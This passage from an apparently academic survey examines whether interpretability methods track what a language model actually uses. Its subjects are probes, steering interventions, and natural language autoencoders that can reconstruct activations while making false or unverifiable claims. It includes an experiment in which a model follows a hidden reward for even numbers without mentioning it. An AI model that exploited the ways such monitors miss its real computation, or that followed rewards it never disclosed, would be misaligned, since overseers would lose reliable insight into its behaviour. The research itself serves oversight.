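Millikan's view supports the earlier objection that an unused state represents nothing, which would leave no content for an explanation to preserve. The objection is worth taking seriously because, as Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. A probe is a decoder that the researcher supplies, and the model's later layers may decode the vector differently or not at all.

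One reply is that information can be useful to someone other than the intended receiver. Shea and colleagues point out that signals carry just as much information when the receiver responds to each one with the worst possible act. An overseer who learns the user's occupation from an activation can act on it even if the chatbot never uses it.

The objection also does not specify which uses count. A chatbot might ignore the user's occupation when asked for the maximum dose of paracetamol, but use it when the user asks for help with a prescription. A researcher who tests only the dosage question will find no use of the occupation. Someone who defines content by use has to choose between use in the contexts tested and use in every context that could arise. Under the wider definition, the state has plenty of content, and an explanation can misreport that content while matching the model's behaviour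 on every tested prompt. The two definitions agree only if the tests cover every context, as in the earlier result that preserving a listener's reward in every possible game requires preserving its belief.

Harding's own criteria for a representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) apply to one task at a time. A task here is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The information criterion requires a probe that predicts the property on unseen inputs. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

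$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. For a property that splits the inputs evenly, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8.

Testing for use is harder because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property. Harding's solution is to consider every plausible decoder $g$, for example every successful linear probe that is no larger than it needs to be. The researcher looks for an intervention $a$ that makes all of them less certain,

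$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),$$

while leaving the rest of the activation alone, and then checks whether the model gets worse at the task. In Harding's example, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If it uses information about whether nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same vector may also record which noun is the subject. An intervention that damages this too could spoil the answer even if the model made no use of number.

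Misrepresentation matters because a model's errors need explaining as well as its successes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying representation to a single task, because a property the model represents should help explain its behaviour on many tasks for which that property matters. Under Harding's criteria, the doctor state would represent the user's occupation for one question but not for another. This is awkward as a theory of what the model represents, but it matches the evidence, since each experiment tests a limited set of prompts. A claim about the model in general needs tests on several tasks.

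### Two states that differ only at the second step

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose a model writes only the tokens x and y, and can be in state A or state B. In both states the next token is x with probability 0.5. The token after that is x with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B, whatever the first token was. These are the probabilities of the possible two-token outputs:

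| State | xx | xy | yx | yy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the test is to predict the next token, the explanation "x and y are equally likely" is perfect for both states, and swapping the states doesn't change the next-token distribution. Over two tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs rises from 0 to $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac19 \approx 1.76$. The explanation is then incomplete, because it doesn't indicate whether the second token will probably be x or y. A test of pragmatic faithfulness therefore has to specify how many tokens ahead it covers.

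A transformer can contain such a pair of states, because two activations may differ in a direction that affects only the next position, through attention. Training encourages this because it adjusts each activation partly for its effect on later predictions. A researcher who swaps A for B and records only one token will wrongly conclude that the difference is unused.

Recording the second token isn't conclusive either. Attention also gives the next position access to the earlier text, so the model might identify the pattern from that text instead of from the swapped activation. The swap would then have no effect even though the distinction between A and B affects the output. To rule this out, the researcher would have to replace the information everywhere it appears.

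If A and B gave the same probabilities for every continuation of every prompt, no behavioural test could distinguish them, though a probe still might. Any difference the probe found would be unused in the strictest sense.

### When a readout counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more than a successful probe before attributing beliefs to a model. They want to know whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false, and set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

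- **Accuracy.** The readout should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rephrasing. A model that rates "Paris is in France" as true should rate "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
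- **Use.** The representation should guide what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments show why accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on statements without negation, and these seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested negated versions of a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original data.

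Coherence is useful because researchers can check it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent readout should give the two possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. However, properties other than truth also pass this test, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement.

The working sense of "belief" in the doctor example requires only that the activation support a probability. Herrmann and Levinstein would call the same state less belief-like because it guides nothing in that conversation. Their requirements come in degrees, so they don't have to say that the model lacks the belief for one question and has it for the next. But on their account, "The model believes the user is a doctor" combines several claims, and a probe supports only some of them.

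### Reading a property and changing it

The experimental gap between readout and use isn't new. In 2021, a method called amnesic probing erased the information that a probe had found and measured what happened to the model's behaviour. It found that a property's ease of decoding need not match its importance to the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recall in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Their own study concerns Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. Four other studies also pair a readout with an intervention:

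- Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, gave Gemma 3 4B stories about gains and losses that were either settled or still open "on paper", a difference that affects how much people go on to gamble. The model then chose a bet and a level of risk.
- Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked yes/no questions about imaginary worlds whose facts contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer.
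- Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied which category a model assigns to a place, person, organisation, organism or research topic.
- Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five speech models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral.

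| Study | Readout | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Scores a true statement above a false one 98% of the time | Remove the probe's direction | 18% of answers flip |
| Walsh and Barkett, Gemma 3 4B | Tells settled from open in 75–93% of held-out pairs | Steer along that direction | Median bet and risk level unchanged |
| Ding and Zhang, Qwen2.5-7B | At least 97% correct, against 35–53% for spoken answers (range over eight models) | Shift the state along one direction | Accuracy moves by at most 2.5 points |
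| Sakata and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, organisms | 90% correct | Exchange one category's direction for another's | Works in 65% of cases |
| Sakata and colleagues, Qwen3 14B, organisms | 80% correct | The same | Works in 12% of cases |
| Peng and Nuchged, five speech models | 75% correct, against 47% for spoken answers | Replace directions that carry emotion but don't directly set the answer scores | At most 2.1 points more answers change than with random directions |

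The effects aren't measured on a common scale, but in every study readout accuracy poorly predicts the size of the effect. The clearest example is Sakata and colleagues' results for organisms, where the two models differ by 10 points in readout and 53 in steering.

*Decodability is Not Causality*, by Tiwari and colleagues, reports that removing a probe direction flipped far more answers than removing random features did, although the title suggests the direction was unused. To find which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features from a large dictionary. Theirs had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

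Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped 6% of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both probe alignment and sensitivity flipped 12%, although this changed the activation by less than half as much. An explanation that lists the features a probe relies on most can therefore miss the ones that affect the answer. Sensitivity alone was no better a guide, since a feature can have a strong potential effect but rarely be active. Removing the top 16 features by sensitivity flipped only 5% of answers.

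### What a failed intervention can mean

An intervention may show no effect because the network doesn't use the state, or because the researcher changed the wrong direction, layer or position, or made too small a change. The output measure may also be too coarse to detect the effect.

Sakata and colleagues found that steering success depended heavily on how the direction was chosen. They looked for category directions in Llama 3.1 8B in three ways and tested them on the same examples. Directions found by averaging the activations of all members of a category steered successfully 16% of the time, and those from a linear classifier 35% of the time. Their own method first approximates how the network turns an item's activation in an earlier layer into its category's activation in a later one, then works backwards from that, and it succeeded 56% of the time. If they had used only the first method,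 they might have concluded that the model makes little use of category information.

The researchers kept only examples for which every model had chosen the right category in a multiple-choice test. Qwen3 14B must therefore have some way to compute an organism's category, even though the extracted directions gave the researchers little control over that computation. So the 12% for Qwen3 14B doesn't show that the model fails to use its information about organisms.

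Peng and Nuchged found that the result can depend on which layer is tested. They replaced part of one recording's activation with the corresponding part from another recording, in which the same speaker said the same words with a different emotion. In Qwen2-Audio, on one of the two sets of recordings, replacing the part outside the directions that set the answer scores had almost no effect at layer 16. At layer 20, this replacement had as large an effect as replacing the part along those directions, but its effect shrank again closer to the output.

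Even at layer 20, the replacement rarely changed the model's answer. It did raise the new emotion's score, but usually not enough to make that emotion the answer. Researchers will therefore conclude that this information is unused or weakly used depending on whether they count changed answers or inspect the scores.

Some of the gap between readout and answers arises after the information has reached the scores. All five speech models were biased towards particular answer options. Peng and Nuchged estimated these biases from unlabelled recordings and corrected for them, which improved every model's accuracy on both sets of recordings, by 1 to 14 points.

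Walsh and Barkett's null result is harder to interpret. They pushed the final token along one direction at one layer, and the mean bet rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale of 1 to 1,000, whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open". The push could have been too weak to matter either way. They argue that its strength can't be the problem because reversing the push should then at least have reversed the effect, but this assumes the push was strong enough to have one.

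The experiment also lacks a convincing positive control, a case in which the same steering clearly works. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether a story's outcome was settled, it was right only 52% of the time without steering. Steering raised the share of "settled" verdicts from 14% to 20%, but this test used a slightly different direction and some prompts with duplicated instructions. The main result could therefore mean either that Gemma ignores whether the outcome is settled when it bets or that the steering method barely affects Gemma.

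Changing the question can also reveal a use of information that the original test missed. On Ding and Zhang's prompts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time on yes/no questions about whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it chose between the two possible directions of causation as options A and B. The activation at the end of the prompt differs between the two cases because the question format is part of the prompt, but the model can clearly use the stated facts.

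Ding and Zhang acknowledge limits to their evidence that the model encodes the right answer even when it gets the yes/no question wrong. The answer their probe predicts is partly confounded with the form of the question, and a probe fitted to one wording transfers only partly to others. They put more weight on six stricter sets of questions, which separate causation from correlation. On those, their probe on Qwen2.5-14B was always right, but so were the model's own answers. This supports the claim that the probe follows the stated facts, but it isn't another case of the model encoding the right answer and giving a wrong one.

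### What a successful intervention can mean

Steering can create an effect that the state never had. Suppose an activation contains a number $d$ between 0 and 1 that records how likely the user is to be a doctor. One later component computes $\max(0, d - 3)$ and makes the answer more technical in proportion to the result. Without steering, the result is always 0, so the model never uses $d$. If a researcher adds 5 to $d$, the result lies between 2 and 3 and the answer becomes more technical. The experiment shows that $d$ can control the answer, but it would be false to say that the model normally tailors its answers to doctors.

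Removing the information is a better test here of whether the model normally uses it, because setting $d$ to 0 keeps $d$ within its usual range and correctly has no effect. Peng and Nuchged's method has a similar advantage because the replacement comes from a real recording, although combining parts of two activations may still produce an activation that no recording would. Removal tests whether the model needs the information for its usual output, while addition tests whether the information is enough to produce a new one.

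A removal can still take out too much. Ding and Zhang compared Qwen2.5-7B's next-token probabilities for pairs of questions that differ in which thing is the cause. Erasing one direction from the activation reduced the difference between the paired outputs by 96%, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the model uses the causal answer they can decode, because they derived the direction from the differences between such pairs. The direction may therefore capture any systematic difference between the two questions, including word order. When they used a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could read about the answer, the difference fell by only 22%, so most of the 96% may reflect something other than the answer.

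Replacing a whole activation is even less specific. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the activation at the last token of each prompt with one from a matched common-sense question. The model then answered 57% of the 42 correctly. The new activation carries everything encoded at that late stage, including any tendency to answer "yes" or "no". The result shows that the activation at this point can determine the answer, but not that information about causes is responsible for the corrected answers.

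In one test by Tiwari and colleagues, removing features flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". They take this as a sign that the features carry evidence of truth, but removing features that simply favour the word "True", whatever the statement, would produce the same one-sided pattern. The test scores a single answer token, so it doesn't show whether the model would also treat the statement differently in a longer answer.

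Checking related answers is one way to distinguish these interpretations. Sakata and colleagues changed the direct category of a place in Llama 3.1 8B and then asked about the larger regions that contain it. When they edited the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also rated Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. An edit that only made the word "Morocco" more likely wouldn't obviously have this effect.

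However, across all the edits that should have changed the country, region and continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent often changed when the country did not, which shouldn't happen if the model worked out the continent from the edited country. The edit seems to affect the region and continent partly without going through the country, so an explanation that traces the new answer step by step from Morocco to Africa would be wrong in many of these cases.

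## Explanations trained to reconstruct the internal state

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn from a version of the substitution test that takes less compute. Training compares each number in the rebuilt activation with the corresponding number in the original, instead of putting the rebuilt activation into the network and checking the output. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement of the method, calls an explanation "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". An explanation that is good in this sense can still misreport the information in the activation, and the rebuilt activation can affect the network's output differently from the original.

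### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. An NLA has two halves, which both start as copies of the target model, whose activations the NLA explains.

The verbaliser turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector and includes a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's usual vector with the activation, and the verbaliser generates a few short paragraphs as it would continue any other prompt. This text is the reconstructor's only input. The reconstructor consists of the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. A learned matrix then multiplies the reconstructor's state at the last token to give an estimate of the activation.

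Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, both halves learn from written summaries. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the passage but never the activation, so its summaries are guesses about the state.
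2. In reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes explanations of new activations and earns more reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original. Each explanation also serves as a training example for the reconstructor, which learns to reduce the same error.

Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs descended into garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also penalise the verbaliser for moving away from the way it wrote after the warm start. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction, the verbaliser in outline maximises

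$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\right] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(V \,\|\, V_0),$$

where $V$ gives the verbaliser's current probabilities for each next token, $V_0$ gives those it had after the warm start, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty preserves a style of writing, but it doesn't check whether the text is true.

The reconstruction score compares the average error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation $\bar{h}$:

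$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

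### What reconstruction error leaves out

Suppose an activation consists of just two numbers, (10, 0.5), and the later layers read only the sign of the second. Its squared length is 100.25. Here are two possible reconstructions:

| Reconstruction | Squared error | 1 − squared error / 100.25 | Sign of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −0.1) | 0.36 | 99.6% | flipped |
| (7, 0.5) | 9 | 91.0% | preserved |

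The first reconstruction has a much smaller error but flips the output. If the sign also records whether the user is a doctor, this reconstruction also supports the wrong belief about the user.

NLAs rescale activations to length 1 before comparing them, so (7, 0.5) would not be penalized for being too short. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem, though, because the squared error of (10, 2), which preserves the sign, is still about six times that of (10, −0.1), which flips it. The objective weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of how later layers use it. Omitting a fact that accounts for 1% of the variation can lower the reconstruction's score by only 0.01.

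A perfect reconstruction, rescaled to the original activation's length, would have the same effect as the original. But a person might still learn nothing true from the text, because the reconstructor need not interpret words as people do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves this.

An explanation can also be true and informative without earning any reward, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and that the explanation is "horizontal". A reader can now rule out two of the four possibilities. But the reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1, and its lowest possible expected error is

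$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Left and right average to zero, so the error is 2, exactly what it would be with no explanation.

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as "right", so the explanation earns credit. Explanations can earn this reward for more kinds of information about the activation, but the reward still doesn't depend on what later layers do.

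### How much of the text is true

Researchers can check an explanation's claims about the text the model was reading, though they can't directly check most claims about the model's internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and compare each with that text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training.

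Broad claims were more reliable than precise ones. Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

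Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims the reconstructor relies on by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much the error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. They noted that this pattern should reduce false claims as training continues, but false claims did not decrease.

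For smaller models, explanations may get worse as reconstruction improves. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and tracked an index that combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects. The index rose with the reconstruction score, and the correlations were 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Some of that correlation comes from worse writing, and "unsupported" is a broader category than "false", so the result doesn't directly contradict the finding on Claude. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted.

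These explanations still carried a lot of information. A judge that saw only the explanation could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Flow-NLA kept most of this usefulness while making fewer unsupported or contradicted claims. On Gemma-3-12B, for example, 61% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% under the standard reward.

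Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA can bring out information that the target model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the questions, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the document itself. However, the verbaliser is a full language model, so it may have inferred some of these facts instead of finding them in the activations.

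Scores for identifying a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer rose over the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction. They also tried directly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this for the last 50 training steps made checkable claims more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the text vague and hedged.

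Zhang and Turner tested how much reconstruction depends on the truth of the explanations by changing the warm start. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one warm-started on ordinary summaries and the other on summaries that Claude was instructed to make entirely false. A second Claude model then scored each claim in the resulting explanations for whether it was true of the source text, allowing partial credit.

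| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Score after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with almost the same score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more truthful and the ordinary one much less truthful.

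The false summaries still contained some information about the passage. Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and a separate NLA whose summaries covered only the end of the passage reached 0.67. The false statements were also related to the text. One claimed that arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. A reconstructor can learn from this that the passage is about textiles. So the experiment shows that reconstruction needs very few true statements, but not that it is possible without information about the passage.

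The experiment used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more truthful than either of the experiment's NLAs, even though its score was lower, at 0.61. This also suggests that the score is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing NLAs for different models.

### Identifying a state without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that there is a more basic problem than invented details. To reconstruct an activation, the text has to identify which activation it is, but it doesn't have to describe what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, the first part of an explanation describes the activation as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the second would not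 lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

Their other example is the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps a reader understand how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, the two would score equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this case is idealised, since real activations carry much more than one concept and the two phrases would not reconstruct identically.

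They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the passage helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor needed only to get close to the right activation. If reconstruction rewarded truth as such, relatedness should have made no difference. Every claim in that experiment was about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

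Descriptions of a state's role can still help reconstruction. "The model is about to answer Austin" narrows down the possible activations considerably, so training can reward it. Training doesn't reward claims that are true but don't help tell activations apart. Zhang and Turner tested this by ending every warm-start summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it from all explanations within 100 steps, presumably because it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor.

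In the doctor example, the same pressure could remove the fact a safety team most needs to predict the chatbot's answer, which is that the answer doesn't depend on the user's occupation. Suppose the chatbot ignores occupation in every question about dosage. Once the explanation describes the user as a doctor asking about a dose, adding "and the answer doesn't depend on the user's occupation" doesn't help identify the activation. Training an NLA only to reconstruct would therefore not reward keeping that clause, even though it is true.

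### Editing the explanation and steering the model

The best evidence that NLA text is connected to behaviour comes from editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model:

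$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the steering might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited explanations so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", and steered the model at the one token where the explanations most clearly mentioned the reward.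 The model then gave odd numbers much more often than without steering, and more often than when steered with a random vector. However, its original preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering maths questions. At breaks between paragraphs, the NLA's explanation ends with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one where the model doubts its work or one where it continues the solution. The table gives the share of next paragraphs whose first sentence contained a marker of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Hmm".

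| Vector added at the break | Where the model had carried on | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards carrying on | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the intended effect wherever one was possible, but random vectors did not. Vitenko kept the steering weak because at higher strengths even control edits suppressed doubt.

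These results show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a vector with a matching effect, but not that the original explanation preserves the state's effect, because subtracting one reconstruction from another can cancel an error they share. Take the activation (10, 0.5) again, and suppose the reconstructor always makes the second number 0.6 too low. The original text then gives (10, −0.1), and an edited text that should give (10, −0.5) gives (10, −1.1). The difference is (0, −1), and adding it to the real activation gives (10, −0.5), which flips the second number's sign as intended. But replacing the real activation with the unedited reconstruction would also flip that sign, when it should change nothing.

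Vitenko's edits worked even though the NLA's reconstruction score on reasoning text was only 0.30. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a more demanding test with the couplet, replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This left the behaviour of Opus 4.6 unchanged, but Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had found that the model plans rhymes. So a state built from text alone can have the intended effect, but the layer may matter a great deal.

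Šekrst and Geld accept that edited words can change behaviour, but argue that a new word directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and that a word which misdescribed the same region would have scored just as well. Only the steered model's output supports the explanation in these experiments, and the reconstruction score adds no further support. They also offer a more cautious reading of the reward experiment, in which the steering vector may act like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The model's response would then show that the state is connected to its choice, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

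This answer is convincing about the score, but Vitenko's paper didn't test whether a handwritten text that doesn't explain the actual activation would produce an equally good vector. If such a text did, the reconstructor would be useful for turning instructions into steering vectors, but its success would be weak evidence that the verbaliser had described the state correctly.

Šekrst and Geld nevertheless want to use editing as a routine check. An auditor would edit a clause about a state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the auditor marks the clause as unverified. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares its behaviour with what the clause implies. This would catch some empty clauses with little effort. But adding a vector can give a state an effect it doesn't normally have, so a clause could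 pass this check and still be wrong about what the state did in the original conversation.

### Training the target model for checkable claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, proposes changing the target model so that researchers can check an explanation's claims against the model's activations. Dingeto first audited 1,517 specific claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true figure is probably higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the reconstruction score depends mainly on the explanation's general subject.

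Dingeto attributes this mostly to specific facts being absent from the activations, because probes recovered them far less accurately than the general subject. However, Dingeto also reports that the model's output layer uses such facts when predicting the next token. If so, the activations contain details that affect the output but barely affect the reconstruction, like the second number in (10, 0.5).

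In a second experiment, Dingeto used stories built from templates, so every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Dependence on this wording was between 53% and 89% for the original reconstructor, but between 8% and 23% for a separately trained one given the same text. The separately trained reconstructor still depended on the true claims.

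Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, because paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But those tests may miss a code that consists of false claims, since a good paraphrase or translation preserves those claims.

Dingeto's remedy is called RECAP. During training, small linear predictors read the target model's activations and try to recover chosen facts, such as which words appeared recently. Their error becomes part of the model's own training loss:

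$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts text, the second measures how well the predictors recover the facts, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The target model therefore learns to store these facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

In the artificial stories, newly trained probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, and the model still predicted text almost as well as before. Newly trained NLAs also reported those facts correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. When its NLA named a word from the recent context, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. Probes were more reliable than the NLA's text. Given one true and one false claim from the NLA, a probe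 ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it has to be part of the target model's training. Further training without the predictors erodes the effect within a few hundred steps.

RECAP also addresses only what activations contain. Dingeto defines faithfulness by whether individual claims about the activation are true and whether the reconstruction depends on them, and explicitly excludes whether an explanation describes the model's later computation. In one test, replacing the activations that held the chosen facts changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003. A chatbot trained this way could store the user's occupation clearly enough for any probe to find and any verbaliser to report, and still give doctors and plumbers the same answer about paracetamol.

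## Explanations judged by the behaviour they predict

NLA training compares activations, whereas the substitution and prediction tests depend on the model's outputs. An explanation can still score well on either test while misdescribing the model's internal state.

### Replacing a state with its explanation

To score a substitution, the researcher runs the network twice on each text, once with the original state $h$ and once with the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$, and averages the divergence between the output distributions:

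$$D_{\text{sub}} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(F(h)\,\|\,F(\hat{h})\big)\right]$$

A score of 0 means the replacement never changed the output. In the earlier two-number example, (7, 0.5) would score 0 and (10, −0.1) would not, because only the first preserves the sign that the later layers use.

Researchers have mostly run this test on sparse autoencoders, with the list of active dictionary features as the explanation. These autoencoders normally learn to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activation, with a penalty for using many features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued that this can waste the dictionary on features that matter little to the output. They instead trained autoencoders to match the outputs of GPT-2, a small language model. The table compares three of their autoencoders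 that harm GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts.

| Trained to match | Features active at once | Features in use overall | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained autoencoder needs fewer than half as many active features as the standard one. This suggests that many of the standard autoencoder's features help to reproduce the activation but do little to reproduce the output.

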